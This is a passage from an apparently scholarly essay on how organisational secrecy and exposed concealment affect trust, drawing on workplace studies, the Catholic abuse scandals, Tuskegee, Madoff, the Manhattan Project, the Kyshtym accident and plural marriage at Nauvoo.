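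These differences could make the laboratory results understate or overstate how much a leader's lie damages trust in real groups, and it is hard to say which. People who have worked together for ten years may explain away a leader's lie because admitting it would devalue those years. Or they may take it much harder than strangers would, as Simmel expected.

These experiments also measured trust in a person, whereas institutional trust would show in how people treated that person's successor. Cooper and colleagues came close to testing this when their advisers changed groups, because the investors stayed and got a new adviser. They mention that the previous adviser's conduct influenced how the new one fared, but their main estimates concern the new adviser's record from earlier groups, so they don't show how much distrust the previous adviser had caused.

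## Surveys and natural experiments on trust, before and after exposure

Surveys and natural experiments, unlike laboratory games, cover people who have worked for the same employer for years, or who could lose their savings or their parish. While members only suspect a secret, researchers can ask them whether they think their leader is hiding something. Once the secret is exposed, researchers can compare people's behavior before and after.

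### Supervisors who seem to be hiding something

Mai, Wang and Slepian, in *Being Left in the Dark*, ran two experiments and a field study on employees who think their supervisor is keeping work secrets from them. In the experiments, 287 and 177 participants did a simulated work task under a supervisor who either withheld information or communicated openly. The field study covered 364 employees of a multinational marketing consultancy and their 77 supervisors. All three studies supported the account that employees who perceive secrecy feel the leader has broken a psychological contract, and so speak up less and do less for the leader beyond their formal duties.

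A psychological contract is the set of unwritten expectations employees hold about what their employer owes them, such as fairness, support, job security and openness. A leader can break it without noticing because its terms are never stated. The director of the polar station never promised to tell the cooks about faults in the water supply, but they assume she will. They don't expect to hear about her salary, so she doesn't break the contract by keeping it private. According to Columbia Business School, where Slepian teaches, the content of the secret matters far less than the exclusion itself.

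This seems to conflict with the laboratory games in which followers who knew less cooperated more. But those followers had no reason to think the leader was choosing to exclude them, whereas an employee who sees a supervisor close the door can blame the supervisor.

The effects were strongest among employees with a low propensity to trust. Columbia Business School explains that trusting employees tend to assume a harmless motive, while less trusting employees suspect unfairness or hostility. Under Bayes' rule, this difference could arise even if both groups interpreted the silence identically. In the worked example among the formal models, one exposed concealment lowered trust from 0.90 to 0.69, a loss of 0.21. The same concealment would lower the trust of a member who began at 0.60 to 0.27, a loss of 0.33. The pattern reverses for very distrustful people, whose losses are smaller because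 they have little trust to begin with.

The experiments support a causal claim because the researchers decided how open each supervisor would be. Columbia Business School reports the direction of the effects but not their size. With 177 people in two equal groups, a difference must reach about 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant by the usual test; with 287 people, it must reach about 0.23. Experiments this small often miss weak effects and tend to exaggerate those they detect.

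The field study collected information from more than one source and in several rounds, so an employee's mood on one day can't explain the result. However, it measured how secretive employees thought their supervisors were. An employee who already felt badly treated may have been quicker to suspect a secret, and a supervisor who hid everything successfully would have counted as open. The 364 pairs also overlap, because each supervisor was paired with nearly five employees on average. If a fifth of the variation in answers came from differences between supervisors, the 364 pairs would provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

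In a closed group, the more serious effect is probably that fewer people speak up. A plumber who thinks the station director is hiding something may not bother to tell her that the pressure has dropped. She then knows less about the station and may take his silence for contentment.

Columbia Business School advises leaders to say what they can't share and why, and quotes Slepian as saying that people respond better when they understand the reasons. This is plausible, but the experiments the school describes compared a secretive supervisor with an open one. Testing the advice would require a third condition, in which the supervisor withholds the same information and explains why. Research on knowledge hiding offers some indirect support. Employees felt less empowered when leaders evaded questions or played dumb, but more empowered when leaders refused and gave a reason. Explaining also has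 a drawback for a leader with a deep secret, because it alerts people who had suspected nothing.

### Long service and lower trust

Small exclusions might also wear trust down over a career. Pearce and Klein (2017), in *Are Secret Proceedings Why Longer Tenured Employees Trust Their Organizations Least?*, analysed questionnaires from a large US government agency and found that employees with longer service trusted the organisation less. Trust was steadily lower with length of service across the whole career, without the sharp early drop that would be expected if recruits soon discovered that the job was not what they had expected. The pattern appeared at every level but was steepest among employees who supervised nobody.

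Pearce and Klein suspect that the cause is the secrecy with which organisations enforce their own policies. They cite legal scholars who favour open courts because public hearings hold judges and the parties to account for honesty, show that the powerful have not bought off the weak, help the law adapt to changing norms and make the state's authority more legitimate. Employers, however, usually deal with misconduct in private. An employee who reports a bullying manager and sees him at his desk a month later can't tell whether the inquiry cleared him, punished him or never took place. After 20 years she may have seen many cases she can't explain, while supervisors, who see more of the process, have seen fewer.

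This kind of secret is shallow, and employers defend it as protecting both accusers and the accused. It also bears on institutional trust, because the employee doubts the procedure.

The agency's data show that trust varies with tenure and rank, but they don't measure secrecy. Newswise, which carried a press release on the research, calls secrecy an important factor undermining trust, whereas the paper suggests only that a lack of information may explain the pattern. Other explanations also fit the data. Long-serving employees have had more time to miss promotions, and those who joined decades ago may have arrived with different expectations. Employees who trust the organisation may also be more likely to become supervisors, which would leave less trusting long-serving employees in the lower ranks.

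*Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports correlations from a 2016 survey of US federal employees. Length of federal service had almost no correlation with whether employees thought their organisation's culture was ethical (0.03) or with their satisfaction with the managers above their own supervisor (−0.01). Neither question asks about trust directly, and a simple correlation can hide a decline that some other change offsets. Still, if trust declined steadily with length of service across the government, these answers would probably show some sign of it.

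An agency could test whether secrecy lowers trust by publishing anonymous summaries of its disciplinary decisions in some offices a year before the others. If it does, trust should rise first in the offices with early publication, and most among employees who supervise nobody. Mayer and Davis found that trust rose after a comparable change, when employees got an appraisal system they considered more acceptable.

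### What the keepers gain

Slepian, Anicich and Halevy focused mainly on the people who keep an organisation's secrets. Across seven studies with 12,211 participants, they found that keeping such secrets makes people feel isolated but also gives them a sense of status. Isolation was associated with stress, and status with finding the work meaningful.

In one experiment, 771 full-time employees each read an advertisement for a job such as software engineer or paralegal. Half the advertisements added that the job involved highly confidential information and a non-disclosure agreement. This raised the isolation readers expected by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, the status by 0.38 and the meaning by 0.25, but made no difference to the stress they expected.

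Another experiment asked 460 employees to recall a real secret of a specified kind. Higher scores mean stronger feelings.

| Secret recalled | Isolation | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's, kept from outsiders and some colleagues | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.96 |
| The organisation's, kept from outsiders only | 2.34 | 2.69 | 3.15 |
| A co-worker's personal secret | 1.96 | 2.23 | 2.30 |

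The top row most resembles an inner circle's position. Hiding something from colleagues as well as outsiders made people lonelier but didn't significantly change status or meaning. The difference between the results for the organisation's secrets and a co-worker's loosely fits Simmel's view that people value knowledge because others lack it, but these figures don't show that excluding one's own colleagues adds to that value.

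The 2016 federal survey had a larger sample (8,419 employees). About 35 per cent either handled information that the law required them to keep secret for national security or foreign affairs, or had been asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement in the previous two years. These employees reported slightly more stress (0.06 points on a five-point scale) and more meaning in their work (0.13 points) than others in the same agency. The difference in meaning fell to 0.07 after adjustment for rank and other characteristics. Overall job satisfaction did not differ consistently. These differences are small, and secret work may be more meaningful because of its purpose rather than its secrecy. The study of job advertisements avoids that problem because it described the same job with and without secrecy, but it measured only what people expected.

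Together with the research by Mai and colleagues, these findings suggest why an inner circle might underestimate how much its secrecy harms other people. The director and her deputies feel the extra status and meaning directly. They also feel their own loneliness, and may take that to be the harm the secret does. They learn of the other 95 people's resentment only if somebody expresses it, and people who feel shut out speak up less. No study has yet asked secret keepers to estimate how the people they exclude feel, then compared those estimates with the excluded people's own answers. Also, most participants in Slepian and colleagues' experiments were following an employer's rules, whereas a leader decides what to hide.

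The management writer Michael Roberto (2024) similarly concludes from experience that people in many organisations are more secretive than they need to be, because the status and meaning they gain from secrecy outweigh its personal drawbacks. He advises leaders to probe people's justifications for secrecy, many of which he finds flimsy.

Slepian and colleagues suggest that managers ease the strain of secrecy by encouraging camaraderie among those who share a secret and by stressing the good the secret does. This may well help the keepers, but it might also make them more comfortable with a secret that ought to end. A study of keepers alone would not detect that effect.

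### Scandals in Catholic parishes

Newspapers began exposing sexual abuse by Catholic priests in the United States in the mid-1980s, and reports multiplied after the Boston Globe wrote about the former priest John Geoghan in January 2002. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing my religion*, identified 3,024 such scandals between 1980 and 2010 and traced what happened in the surrounding zip codes. They dated each scandal from the first news article about the accusation, which usually appeared decades after the alleged abuse.

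Their method, an event study, compares how places change before and after an event with how unaffected places change over the same years. In simplified form, they estimated:

outcome = *a* × (scandals in the last 0–3 years) + *b* × (scandals 4 or more years ago) + *c* × (scandals in the next 2 years) + controls

The controls remove lasting differences between zip codes, nationwide changes from year to year, and trends within each state. If the method is sound, the coefficient *c* should be close to zero, because people can't react to a scandal before they hear of it.

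| Outcome in the zip code | 0–3 years after (*a*) | 4 or more years after (*b*) | 1–2 years before (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Catholic schools | −0.023 | −0.068 | 0.007 |
| Employees of religious organisations | −1.1% | −3.0% | −0.1% |
| Charitable gifts listed on tax returns | −0.3% | −1.3% | 0.4% |
| Average income | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The long-term figure for schools means that roughly one school closed for every 15 scandals. Bottan and Perez-Truglia calculate that the scandals explain 23 per cent of the loss of 1,130 Catholic schools between 2002 and 2010. The 3 per cent fall in religious employees covers every faith. Catholics made up about 30 per cent of the population in affected counties, so this corresponds to a fall of roughly 9 per cent in Catholic religious employees.

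The check works for the first three rows but not for income, which was already slightly higher in affected places before the scandal. That difference probably doesn't explain the fall in giving, since people with higher incomes would normally give more.

The damage grew for about four years, as further accusers and court cases came to light, and was still present after more than ten. Dills and Hernández-Julian (2012) had reported only small effects on Catholic schools, but they compared scandals with enrolment in the same year. A survey taken in the first months after an exposure could also underestimate the damage.

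In Cooper and colleagues' laboratory game, by contrast, the effect of bad advice soon faded, but the investors stayed and kept seeing how the advice turned out. A family that leaves a parish no longer sees whether it has reformed, which may be one reason so few return.

People withdrew from the institution without clearly giving up what it taught. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no significant change in belief in God or an afterlife, or in trust in other people. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out small changes, but they rule out a fall as large as the fall in participation. Voter turnout and census form return rates barely changed. Some Catholics joined other denominations in the first three years but later had no religious affiliation. Hungerman also studied the scandal and concluded that a shock to one religious group can affect others.

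UCLA Anderson Review reports that the decline in donations to the church could amount to $2.36 billion a year, compared with about $3 billion it had paid in judgments and settlements over several decades.

These results come from people who could stop attending mass and enrol their children elsewhere. Members of a closed group might lose as much trust without leaving, so counting departures would not detect the loss.

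The method probably also misses part of the reaction. Controls for nationwide changes remove anything that affected the whole country equally, so the estimates capture only the additional effect of having a scandal nearby. The Globe had reported that church officials moved Geoghan between parishes although they knew of complaints against him. If Catholics everywhere lost some faith in their bishops on reading this, the estimates would not include that loss.

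### The Tuskegee study

Researchers from the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, in 1932. According to Stanford Medicine's *Tuskegee's legacy*, they observed 399 black men with the disease for 40 years, although effective treatment was available for most of that time. The study was kept secret from the men, who thought they were receiving medical care, but reports of it appeared in medical journals. The press exposed it in 1972.

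Alsan and Wanamaker, in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the revelation had harmed black men who had no part in the study. They used a triple difference, which compares older black men with other groups, before and after 1972, at varying distances from the study's victims. An example with invented numbers of doctor visits per year illustrates the calculation:

| Group | Before 1972 | After 1972 | Change |
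|---|---|---|---|
| Older black men living near Macon County | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Older black men living far away | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Older white men living near Macon County | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| Older white men living far away | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |

Among black men, visits near Macon County fell by 0.8 relative to visits far away. Among white men, they fell by 0.3, perhaps because some clinics in the area closed. The difference, a fall of 0.5 specific to older black men living nearby, is the estimated effect of the revelation.

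Alsan and Wanamaker found that the disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study was associated with more mistrust of medicine, fewer visits to doctors and hospitals, and higher mortality among older black men. Their estimates imply that black men's life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years. This would account for about 35 per cent of the 1980 gap between black and white men, which implies a total gap of a little over four years.

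If the estimate is right, exposing a secret can lead to deaths among people who stop relying on an institution that could still help them. But the inference holds only if nothing else changed around 1972 that affected older black men in particular, and affected them more near Macon County. That condition is hard to meet in a region where hospitals had only recently desegregated and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, was a few years old. The method also works only if the effect varied with distance, although newspapers all over the country carried the story. If the story had frightened black men in Chicago and Alabama equally, a comparison by distance would find no effect.

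Kaestner (2024) re-examined the data and found no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised black male mortality. He argues that the original analysis rests on unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty methods, but accepts that the study could plausibly have created mistrust of doctors. The mortality claim needs more evidence than the mistrust claim, because people who distrust doctors may still see one when ill, and a missed appointment doesn't always shorten a life. The estimate of 1.5 years is therefore in dispute, and the case for some loss of trust is stronger than the case for the deaths.

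### Investors after Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a New York investment business that paid withdrawals from other clients' deposits and sent all its clients statements of fictitious profits. He confessed to his sons in December 2008, and they reported him. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used the locations of his victims to compare communities with more and less exposure to the fraud.

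Residents of the more exposed communities withdrew money from investment advisers and increased their deposits at banks. Advisers in those places were also more likely to close. Some of the people who withdrew their money were therefore punishing, or protecting themselves from, firms that had taken no part in Madoff's fraud. Advisers who also offered services that involve closer contact with clients, such as financial planning, lost less. The pattern suggested that distrust had spread through social ties with the victims.

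The rise in bank deposits helps to rule out the possibility that families who had lost their savings were withdrawing money to live on, because they would have drawn on their bank accounts too. Comparing communities also removes much of the effect of the financial crisis, which frightened investors everywhere that winter. It can't remove all of it, because Madoff's clients were wealthy and tended to live near other wealthy people, whose investments the crisis may have hit differently.

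The advisers' losses are more direct evidence about institutional trust than most laboratory results, because investors judged a whole profession by one member's conduct. But we can't tell from their response whether they thought other advisers were dishonest or had lost confidence in the regulators who were supposed to catch a fraud.

### The wrong and the hiding of it

When a concealed wrong is exposed, people learn about the wrong and the concealment at the same time. To find out how much of the polar crew's anger comes from each, a researcher would need a second station where the well failed just as badly but the director told the crew immediately.

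Bottan and Perez-Truglia can separate the effect of the news from that of the original abuse, because the two were usually decades apart and participation fell only after the news. If a priest allegedly abused children in town A in 1975 and was working in town C when a newspaper accused him in 2003, they count both towns as having a scandal, although nobody alleges any abuse in town C. The effects were similar in both kinds of place, so harm to local children, or the cost of lawsuits over it, can't be the whole explanation. But parishioners in town C did learn that a man accused of abuse had been saying mass for them, and perhaps also that the diocese had known. The data don't distinguish dioceses that had hidden earlier complaints from those that had received none.

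In both the Alabama and New York cases, concealment was part of the wrong itself. The men in Macon County went untreated because researchers misled them about what they were receiving, and a Ponzi scheme like Madoff's collapses once clients know how it works. There is therefore no comparison case in which the same thing happened openly.

So far, only experiments have separated the effect of concealment from the effect of the misdeed. In Mai and colleagues' simulated tasks, the supervisor withheld information but no misdeed was revealed, so participants reacted to secrecy alone. Schweitzer and colleagues held the bad treatment constant and varied only the lie, which on its own prevented trust from recovering fully. However, their participants had only a few dollars at stake, and Mai and colleagues' secretive supervisors were never exposed.

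Court records might allow a test with higher stakes. Lawsuits have forced some dioceses to release their files, which can show whether a bishop had received complaints about a priest before newspapers reported the abuse. A researcher could then compare trust in parishes where the bishop had known with trust in parishes where he had not. But a priest whose bishop protects him has more time to abuse children, so parishes with a cover-up will tend to have more victims. Comparing only parishes with equal numbers of victims would remove that difference, but it would also exclude some of the harm the concealment caused.

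## Case histories: secret nuclear weapons programmes

Researchers can rarely survey people inside a secret organisation while the secret is being kept. For the first nuclear weapons, some of the missing evidence has come from workers' memoirs and interviews, and governments have since opened many of their files. The best documented case is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making.

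### Who knew what

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, required compartmentalisation and called it the heart of security in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962).

Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the much more common uranium-238. Many of the operators were young women just out of high school, who turned knobs to keep a needle within a set range. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk given about thirty years later, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that senior staff there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them did not know what they were doing. Many found out from the radio after the bombing of Hiroshima. Mary Lowe Michel, a typist, remembered people dancing in the streets that night while she sat in her dormitory room and cried over her small part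 in the bombing.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos in New Mexico, wanted the scientists designing the bomb there to discuss the design freely. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, that section heads met every other week and that he relied on Oppenheimer's clear summaries to understand each problem. This openness covered the physics, but most of the scientists knew much less about the other sites, the intelligence on Germany or the plans for using the bomb.

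Congress paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, but few members knew what the money was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a plant in Washington State. He dropped the inquiry at the request of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Truman then knew that something was being kept from him, which most of his colleagues did not. Stimson briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, but Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Even his predecessor, Franklin Roosevelt, relied on very few people for information about the project. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's 1965 recording, *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves said that as far as he knew, only the science administrator Vannevar Bush kept the White House informed.

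### Szilard's criticism and Groves's defence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped start the American effort, argued that compartmentalisation had delayed it. In 1940, he wrote, restrictions reduced contact at Columbia University between the group in which he and Enrico Fermi studied how uranium splits and Harold Urey's group, which studied how to separate its isotopes. Szilard's group had made the relevant measurements, but nobody noticed that a small weight of separated uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The American government learned this from Britain in mid-1941, because a few British physicists had been free to discuss both subjects.

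Britain was less open than Szilard supposed. In 1939, Rotblat proposed bomb research to James Chadwick, his superior in Liverpool. Chadwick did not tell him whether anyone else was working on it, and Rotblat carried on alone for a long time. The two countries also differed in ways other than their secrecy rules, such as how urgently they feared a German attack. Szilard's explanation of the delay is plausible, but secrecy may not account for all of it.

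Groves thought his rule made people more efficient as well as safer, because it kept them at their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity. Goldberg (1995) adds in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. Most of the others, such as pipework and construction, required no knowledge of nuclear physics.

Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, wrote in his memoirs that he had the young operators compete against scientists with doctorates on the same separation equipment, and the operators produced more. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. The story supports Groves, though Nichols was hardly a neutral witness. It is also compatible with Szilard's complaint, because knowing the purpose of the work can distract someone whose job is to keep a needle steady, while a physicist who needs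 a colleague's result can't get far without it.

### A lecture for the computing group

Feynman's best-known story about secrecy concerns a group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy the bomb would release. The group was made up of young soldiers picked by the Army for their engineering ability, who processed columns of numbers without knowing what they meant. Oppenheimer got permission from the security office for Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, they were thrilled to learn that they were fighting a war, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. The group then solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the nine months before.

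That is a ninefold increase, from a third of a problem a month to three. Feynman said that telling them was all it took, but his own account includes other causes. His predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had stopped supervising because he was absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents. The group also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours. If this alone doubled or tripled the output, the remaining increase was between three and four and a half times, and was due to the lecture, a new boss and growing experience together. The soldiers may have helped to devise the coloured cards, though, in which case the lecture also contributed to the gain from running several problems at once.

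The work of Feynman's team in the last rush before the first bomb test is more persuasive evidence than the totals. Feynman's wife had just died, and he could not supervise the team for three days. They noticed that a wrong number at first affected only the neighbouring cards, then spread a little further with each cycle. They therefore reran a deck of about ten cards around the error while the main deck of fifty kept going, and merged the correction later. They might have spotted the pattern without knowing that they were working on a bomb, but they would have had less reason to look for it.

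This account comes from Feynman's memory alone. OSTI's *Richard Feynman*, a US Department of Energy history, confirms that he led a group in the theoretical division, but not how fast the soldiers worked. The printed talk also gives 1 divided by 273 as 0.004115226337, which is 1 divided by 243. Whoever made the mistake, it is a reason to treat the figures of nine and three as approximate.

The lecture seems to have improved performance and cohesion. It did not improve accountability, since the soldiers gained no say over the bomb and the security office still decided who could hear about it.

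### Uranium in the wrong boxes

Feynman's second story is about safety. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see why, although the Army at first refused. He saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material in the same way. They said they would, unaware that it might explode.

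The Army had estimated that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium, and that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman said that a hundredth as much uranium in solution could start a reaction that would kill people nearby. The modern figure is roughly 800 grams, a twenty-fifth of the Army's estimate. When Feynman inspected the plant himself, he found boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall, which Segrè had missed.

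An officer asked Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they could not follow rules they didn't understand. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

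The physicists at Los Alamos understood slow neutrons but didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, while the staff at Oak Ridge knew about the storage but not the neutrons. Only someone who knew both could see the hazard, and Groves's secrecy rule kept the two sites from sharing what they knew. The Army intended this separation, but nobody deliberately hid a danger, so the case falls between concealment and the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. Accountability improved when Los Alamos could refuse to vouch for the plant, because this forced an officer with authority to weigh secrecy against safety.

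Feynman believed that the plant would have blown up without the warning. That judgement is his alone, but an accident in June 1958 showed that the hazard was real. Enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at one of the Oak Ridge plants and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. The plant's managers understood the physics by then, so sharing that knowledge had not been enough to prevent an accident.

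### Who knew that Germany had no bomb

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Evidence that he would not do so reached different people at very different times.

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that the German project was going nowhere | Manhattan Project intelligence staff |
| January 1944 | Groves replied that a German bomb was unlikely but that he could not yet rule it out | Senior British and American officials |
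| June 1944 | Stimson spoke of the race with Germany in the past tense | A few members of Congress |
| October 1944 | Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb | Rotblat |
| Late November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of an intelligence mission called Alsos, reached the same conclusion from evidence in Strasbourg | Groves |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrendered | Everybody |

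The Manhattan Project's secrecy hindered American efforts to assess German nuclear progress. According to the Nuclear Museum, ordinary military intelligence could not make this assessment because the project would tell it nothing about atomic energy, so the Army set up Alsos in late 1943.

The October date depends on Rotblat's own account. He insisted on it in the Nuclear Museum interview, when a surprised historian pointed out that it came before the Strasbourg discovery. In The New York Review of Books, a physicist who had exchanged emails with him dated the news after Strasbourg. The earlier date is possible, since Chadwick headed the British team and British intelligence had been confident for most of a year. Either way, Rotblat knew months before most of his colleagues.

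In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat says that when he asked to leave the Manhattan Project, the security chief forbade him to discuss his reasons with anybody. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. This was paltering, because it was true but misleading. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without hearing the reasons he had been forbidden to discuss, which might have applied to them too.

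Rotblat's disillusionment had begun in March 1944, when Groves said at dinner with the Chadwicks that the bomb was meant to subdue the Russians. In 1985 Rotblat remembered Groves describing this as the "real purpose", but in 1989 he remembered it as only one purpose. No other guest's account settles the wording. The remark is consistent with Groves's 1954 testimony that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after taking charge.

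Rotblat thought that most of the others would have stayed even if they had known. He said that some wanted to see whether the theory worked, some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, some feared for their careers, and the majority had no moral qualms. He was generalising from conversations, but later events partly support him. Everyone knew by 8 May 1945 that Germany was beaten, and the first test was still 69 days away. CERN Courier notes that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to go on. By then, however, they had nearly finished the bomb, so an announcement the previous December, with much of the work still ahead, might have had a stronger effect.

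Groves had some excuse for his silence, because he could not be sure that Germany had nothing until Alsos had captured its laboratories, and Goudsmit also wanted further confirmation. Years later, in a passage reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit called the Strasbourg evidence irrefutable, which sounds more certain than he was at the time. Groves could still have told the scientists what he knew and how sure he was.

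### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes this decision as the start of a protest at the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, briefed his staff on 2 June because he believed that scientists should take part in the decision. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, were able to object only because of this briefing, and nine days later they finished a report opposing a surprise attack.

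Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that they had lived in constant apprehension of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. If so, the evidence from Strasbourg had failed to reach or convince them for more than five months. But they had a motive to stress the fear, since they were explaining why people who had built the weapon now opposed using it.

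The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, argued against a surprise nuclear attack mainly because it would damage trust. The scientists wanted international control of nuclear weapons, and they doubted that other countries would believe a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it on a city. They proposed to demonstrate it first, before representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. Their proposal implied that the way a government reveals a secret can affect trust separately from the secret itself.

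The protest changed little. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), which four senior project scientists delivered on 16 June, recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon in advance, but found no acceptable alternative to military use. Wikipedia's *Franck Report* records that the Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June. The objectors stayed in their jobs and kept to official channels, so the project lost no staff or time. Those channels led only to the officials whose plan they opposed, and members of Congress who might have taken their side could not read their report.

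Secrecy continued to protect those officials after the war. When one of the report's writers, Eugene Rabinowitch, asked to publish it in 1946, Army censors demanded changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that several of the cuts were purely political. In an update two years later, he deciphered a sentence that the censors had blacked out in the original. It warned that unannounced use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though he was not quite sure of the word "nascent". Because these documents were written at the time, they are better evidence than Feynman's stories, at least about what people argued and what officials suppressed.

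### The spies

Secrecy failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, the country Groves most wanted to exclude. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and at least two other people there passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a near copy in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and colleagues had guessed that other nations would need three or four years to catch up, without taking spying into account.

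Fuchs's success lends some support to Groves's case for restricting information, because the scientists at Los Alamos shared more with one another than people at the other sites did. But security agents also pursued the wrong man, compiling a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets. He refuted it by showing that he had been elsewhere on the dates they gave. Fuchs, meanwhile, was driving secrets to Santa Fe in a car he also lent to Feynman. By the summer of 1945 Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress.

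### Mayak and the Kyshtym explosion

The Soviet Union made plutonium at Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that started up in 1948. Its workers lived in a fenced city, now called Ozersk, which appeared on no public map. On 29 September 1957 an underground tank of radioactive waste exploded after its cooling failed. Most of the material fell close by, but about a tenth drifted north-east over farms and villages. The accident took its name from Kyshtym, the nearest town on public maps.

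People in the closed city knew that they worked for a secret plant, and some heard the blast, so the accident was at most a shallow secret to them, but it was a deep one to the villagers downwind. A regional newspaper went beyond withholding information and falsely attributed the strange glow in the sky to the northern lights. The authorities moved about 1,100 people out of the worst-hit villages within two weeks, and roughly 10,000 in all within two years, without telling them the real reason. Some families unknowingly ate contaminated food for months before they moved.

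The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989, almost 32 years later. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, had described it in 1976, but the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of an accident long before and had not published them. Its silence helped the secret last, even though the US government was a rival with no loyalty to the people keeping it.

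Many residents of Ozersk nevertheless stayed loyal to the plant. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown explains this as a bargain in which residents accepted surveillance and health risks in return for well-stocked shops, good schools and housing, and safety from crime, all of which most Soviet citizens lacked. She reports that residents still wanted to keep the fence after the Soviet Union fell.

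Fear of the secret police could instead explain the residents' loyalty, and Brown's comparison with Richland, the town that served the American plutonium plant in Washington State, helps to test this. People in Richland could leave and vote, yet many defended their plant in much the same way, even though it had also released radioactivity without telling its neighbours. Prosperity and dependence on one employer therefore seem to explain part of the loyalty. Selection also seems to explain part of it, since the authorities in both towns chose who could move in, and those in Ozersk expelled people they thought unreliable. Brown's interviews took place decades later and could not include residents who had already died.

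### What the war supplied

Members of the Manhattan Project shared an enemy, which affected how they responded to information. Feynman at first refused to join, but after returning to his thesis for about three minutes, he thought about Hitler and changed his mind. His soldiers worked harder after his lecture because they approved of the purpose he described. Rotblat, however, left after learning something about the purpose of his work. Openness can therefore strengthen a group or break it up, depending on whether its members approve of what they learn.

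Wartime consensus made secrecy easier to accept. Workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, but they knew that war work was often secret, so the silence gave them little reason to suspect their managers. An organisation that keeps secrets in peacetime, such as a company developing AI, can't count on its staff to reason this way.

The Manhattan Project's main secret came out at the end of the war, when Truman announced the bomb on the day of the Hiroshima attack and the government published a technical history within a week. The leaders disclosed it themselves while most of their staff were celebrating, so the episode is weak evidence of how those workers would have reacted if someone else had exposed the secret. Secrecy at Mayak had no comparable end date, and its managers could always cite the Cold War as a reason to wait another year, while people downwind went on living on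 contaminated land.

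## Case histories: religious movements and companies

Governments used laws and police to keep the bomb programmes secret, but religious movements and companies have to guard their own secrets, mostly through loyalty, contracts and threats. They failed to do so in four well-documented cases: the Latter-day Saints at Nauvoo in the 1840s, the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo, the blood-testing company Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

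### Plural marriage in Nauvoo

Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saint movement, led the city of Nauvoo, Illinois, as both prophet and mayor. In April 1841 he secretly married Louisa Beaman, although he was already married to Emma Smith. According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Plural Marriage in Kirtland and Nauvoo* (2016), about 29 other men and 50 women had entered plural marriages by the time Joseph Smith died in June 1844. With Smith and his thirty or more wives, that makes roughly 110 people in a city of about 11,000.

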